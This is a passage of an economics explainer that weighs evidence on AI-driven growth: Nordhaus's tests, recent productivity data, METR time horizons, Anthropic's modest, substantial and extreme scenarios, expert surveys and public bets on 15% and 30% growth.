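| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | – |
| Information technology is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but not computers themselves | Over a century away |
| Productivity is accelerating outside information technology | No | – |

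The last test is to look for gains that the statistics attribute to the wrong industry. If official figures understate how much computers have improved, the companies that use computers should appear to become unusually productive.

Nordhaus concluded that a rapid acceleration was not near. He also checked 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 onwards. Categories with faster-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology's share, however, rose as its prices fell.

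The tests were reasonable, but the dates are weak evidence because Nordhaus extended the trend in capital's share in a straight line. The share could rise much faster once AI began to replace workers. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, capital's share rises from 40% to 55% in about four years, roughly eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's trend.

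### What has changed since 2015

Nordhaus's data end around 2015, and productivity growth seems to have changed little since. He put it at 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.97% for the five years to 2025. US GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year over the same period. World growth, at 3.5% in 2025, hasn't accelerated either.

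The other signs don't suggest acceleration either. Recent estimates of the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour are mostly below 1, and the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen since the late 1990s. Nordhaus found that capital's share of income had risen, but the 40% that Korinek and colleagues use as the starting point for their scenarios is a conventional figure, too rough to show whether the rise has continued.

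Investment has changed more. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a Business Today report that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the year to September 2026. That is a large contribution in an economy that usually grows by 2% to 3% a year. But the figure measures company spending on AI capacity, which adds to GDP whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. American companies also import some of the equipment, which reduces the net effect on GDP.

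### Fast AI progress, slow economic growth

Measures of what AI can do have changed far more than any of these economic figures. One of the best known is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a November 2026 report on how well AI can do AI research, METR finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold a year.

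| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, mostly on software tasks | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| Freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| US productivity growth per year | 1.0% (2000–2014) | 0.97% (2021–2025) |

The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. The freelance figures come from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test AI agents on real paid projects. Anthropic reported the latest score, for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index is more closely tied to economic activity than a test of software skills is, but it measures what AI could do for clients, not how much work they give it.

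Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around the time developers began training models to reason at length, but one of its four measures kept rising in a straight line. That measure is a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, may be an earlier sign of idea feedback. Using figures that OpenAI published for its own models, METR calculated in November 2026 that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. AI that helps with AI research could have this effect, but so could more computing power or better data, and the loss figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

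Korinek and colleagues' starting values help explain why none of this is visible in productivity. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work tasks and that people used it in about a tenth of cases, so AI was involved in 1.4% of all work. It raised productivity on that work by between 35% and 57%. Labour accounts for 60% of income, so these figures imply that AI had raised productivity across the economy by only 0.25% to 0.4% in total. Ordinary fluctuations in a single year could hide a gain of that size.

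### What GDP leaves out

GDP records what people pay for, so it largely leaves out the value of a free chatbot that helps with homework or a tax return. Experts surveyed in June and July 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* estimated that the average US chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month, or $5,400 a year. If 100 million Americans valued AI that highly, the total would be $540 billion, or 1.8% of a $30 trillion economy. Counting all of it would add less than half a percentage point to annual growth since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

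The experts expect this value to reach $18,000 a year by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. For the same 100 million people, GDP would then leave out roughly another percentage point of growth a year. That would be a serious error in an economy growing by 2%, but far too small to hide growth of 15% or 30%. In a 2019 experiment, people valued search engines at about $17,500 a year, so GDP left out large benefits of this kind long before chatbots.

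The benefits of AI are more likely to show in growth figures when businesses use it. Nordhaus notes that when statisticians understate the quality of something companies buy, the gain still appears in those companies' output. Measured growth for the whole economy is too low only when statisticians understate the quality of goods and services sold to final users.

Official statistics might also miss things that AI systems produce but no person buys. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to count such "weird" output, such as construction by autonomous AI in outer space, even if the official figures exclude it.

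### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues model the US economy to 2030 in three scenarios. The scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ mainly in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Growth in that share per year from mid-2026 | 35% | 85% | 140% |
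| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Productivity growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Capital's share of income | 41% | 44% | 55% |

Almost all of the difference in GDP between the scenarios appears after 2027, partly because each is assumed to follow an S-shaped curve from the same starting point. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities improve and how fast the technology spreads. The scenarios should diverge in the share of work that involves AI well before they diverge in GDP, since that share grows by a third a year in the modest scenario and more than doubles every year in the extreme one.

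The extreme scenario also depends on an investment boom that makes the capital stock 56% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors add more capital in five years than historical saving rates would imply. With a weaker investment response, AI raises GDP by 21% instead of 32%.

Even growth of 15% in 2030 would not show that growth was again rising with the size of the economy. In this scenario, the technology that comes from research improves by 2.02% a year, compared with 1.67% without AI, so idea feedback contributes very little. Most of the growth comes from AI taking over existing work, which ends once AI does all the work it can, so the result could be a one-off rise in the level of output. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics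 and some of the feedback between research and automation. To identify a new regime, economists would need to see fast growth continue after the spread of AI had levelled off, or research progress accelerate as the economy grew.

News coverage has treated the extreme scenario as a forecast. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) attributes the $44 trillion figure to Anthropic's models, as cited by the company's co-founder Jack Clark. That figure matches the extreme scenario, in which GDP is 49% above its 2024 level, but Korinek and colleagues do not assign a probability to any scenario.

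### Why forecasts differ so much

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Some estimates are for productivity and others for total output, but most of the range comes from a few assumptions.

The lowest estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If automation cuts labour costs by 27% on each of these tasks, and labour makes up a little under 60% of total costs, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade.

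Multiplying the same three quantities comes close to Korinek and colleagues' results. In their modest scenario, 4% of work, a gain of 0.30 in logarithms and a labour share of 60% give 0.7%. In the extreme scenario, 30% of work and a gain of 0.80 give about 14%. Acemoglu's method therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect. His answer depends mainly on his expectation that AI will do little work by 2034, and surveys of workers and companies can track how much it does.

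The highest estimates rely on a different process, in which AI does nearly all work and machines accumulate without a shortage of labour. Korinek and Donghyun Suh got growth of 18% a year by assuming full automation within 20 years. The 30-point estimate comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, in which the world invests heavily in computing power because the future returns are so large. In that model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, not far below total US output. Actual investment was far lower, so the world has already departed from the path that leads to 30%. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

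Surveys show what experts think after weighing such models against other evidence. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed economists, AI experts and forecasters with strong track records. The economists gave a 14% chance to the study's rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030 while being as cheap and reliable as they are.

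| Forecast of US growth in the late 2040s | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | Middle 80% of the range, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Skilled forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. This is a good reason to expect only 3.3% growth in the years before 2030, even if AI progress is rapid. It is less convincing for the late 2040s, when businesses would have had almost two decades to adopt machines that can do most jobs. Slow adoption would also delay some of the gains until those years. The other factors the economists cited, including an ageing population, trade wars and people leaving the workforce, would have to offset a great deal of automation to keep growth at 3.5%.

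The Forecasting Research Institute's summer survey found somewhat higher expectations. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The two surveys used different panels and covered different groups of countries, so the gap between their results doesn't show that opinion has shifted.

The public's beliefs about AI imply faster growth sooner. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults how capable and how widely used AI would be by 2030, then entered their answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year, and the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 10%. Most respondents probably didn't have a growth rate in mind, so this mainly shows that fairly ordinary beliefs about AI can imply growth well above the recent trend.

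### The bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, five people bet on whether US output per person would rise by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it would, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other.

The 15% is measured from the highest level output per person had reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession won't be enough. Population includes only humans, even if official statistics start to count AI systems. Moll's baseline of 4% to 5% growth falls well short of the target, but the extreme scenario would just reach it.

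By November, EconoTimes was reporting that Moll's stakes had grown, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and that Hanson had joined Moll's. Hanson's position is compatible with his forecast of a doubling time of a month or less, because he expects that change within a century or so, not necessarily by 2033.

At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of 15% growth is 20%. Money would probably be worth less to both sides in a much richer world, so this isn't quite the probability they settled on. If a dollar were worth half as much to the winners in that world, the break-even chance would be one in three. Caplan and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett dealt with part of this problem in their 2023 *Explosive Growth Bet* by staking shares in the US stock market instead of a fixed sum. They also agreed on odds of four to one, but Barnett wins only if world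 output rises at least 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043.

The outcome of each bet depends on its deadline as well as its target. If the fast sector from the first example made up 1% of the economy at the end of 2026 and its prices moved in line with prices elsewhere, total growth would be 6.5% in 2033 and would not pass 15% until 2037, so MacAskill would lose. If the world economy followed the same path, its growth would pass 30% in 2040, in time for Barnett to win.
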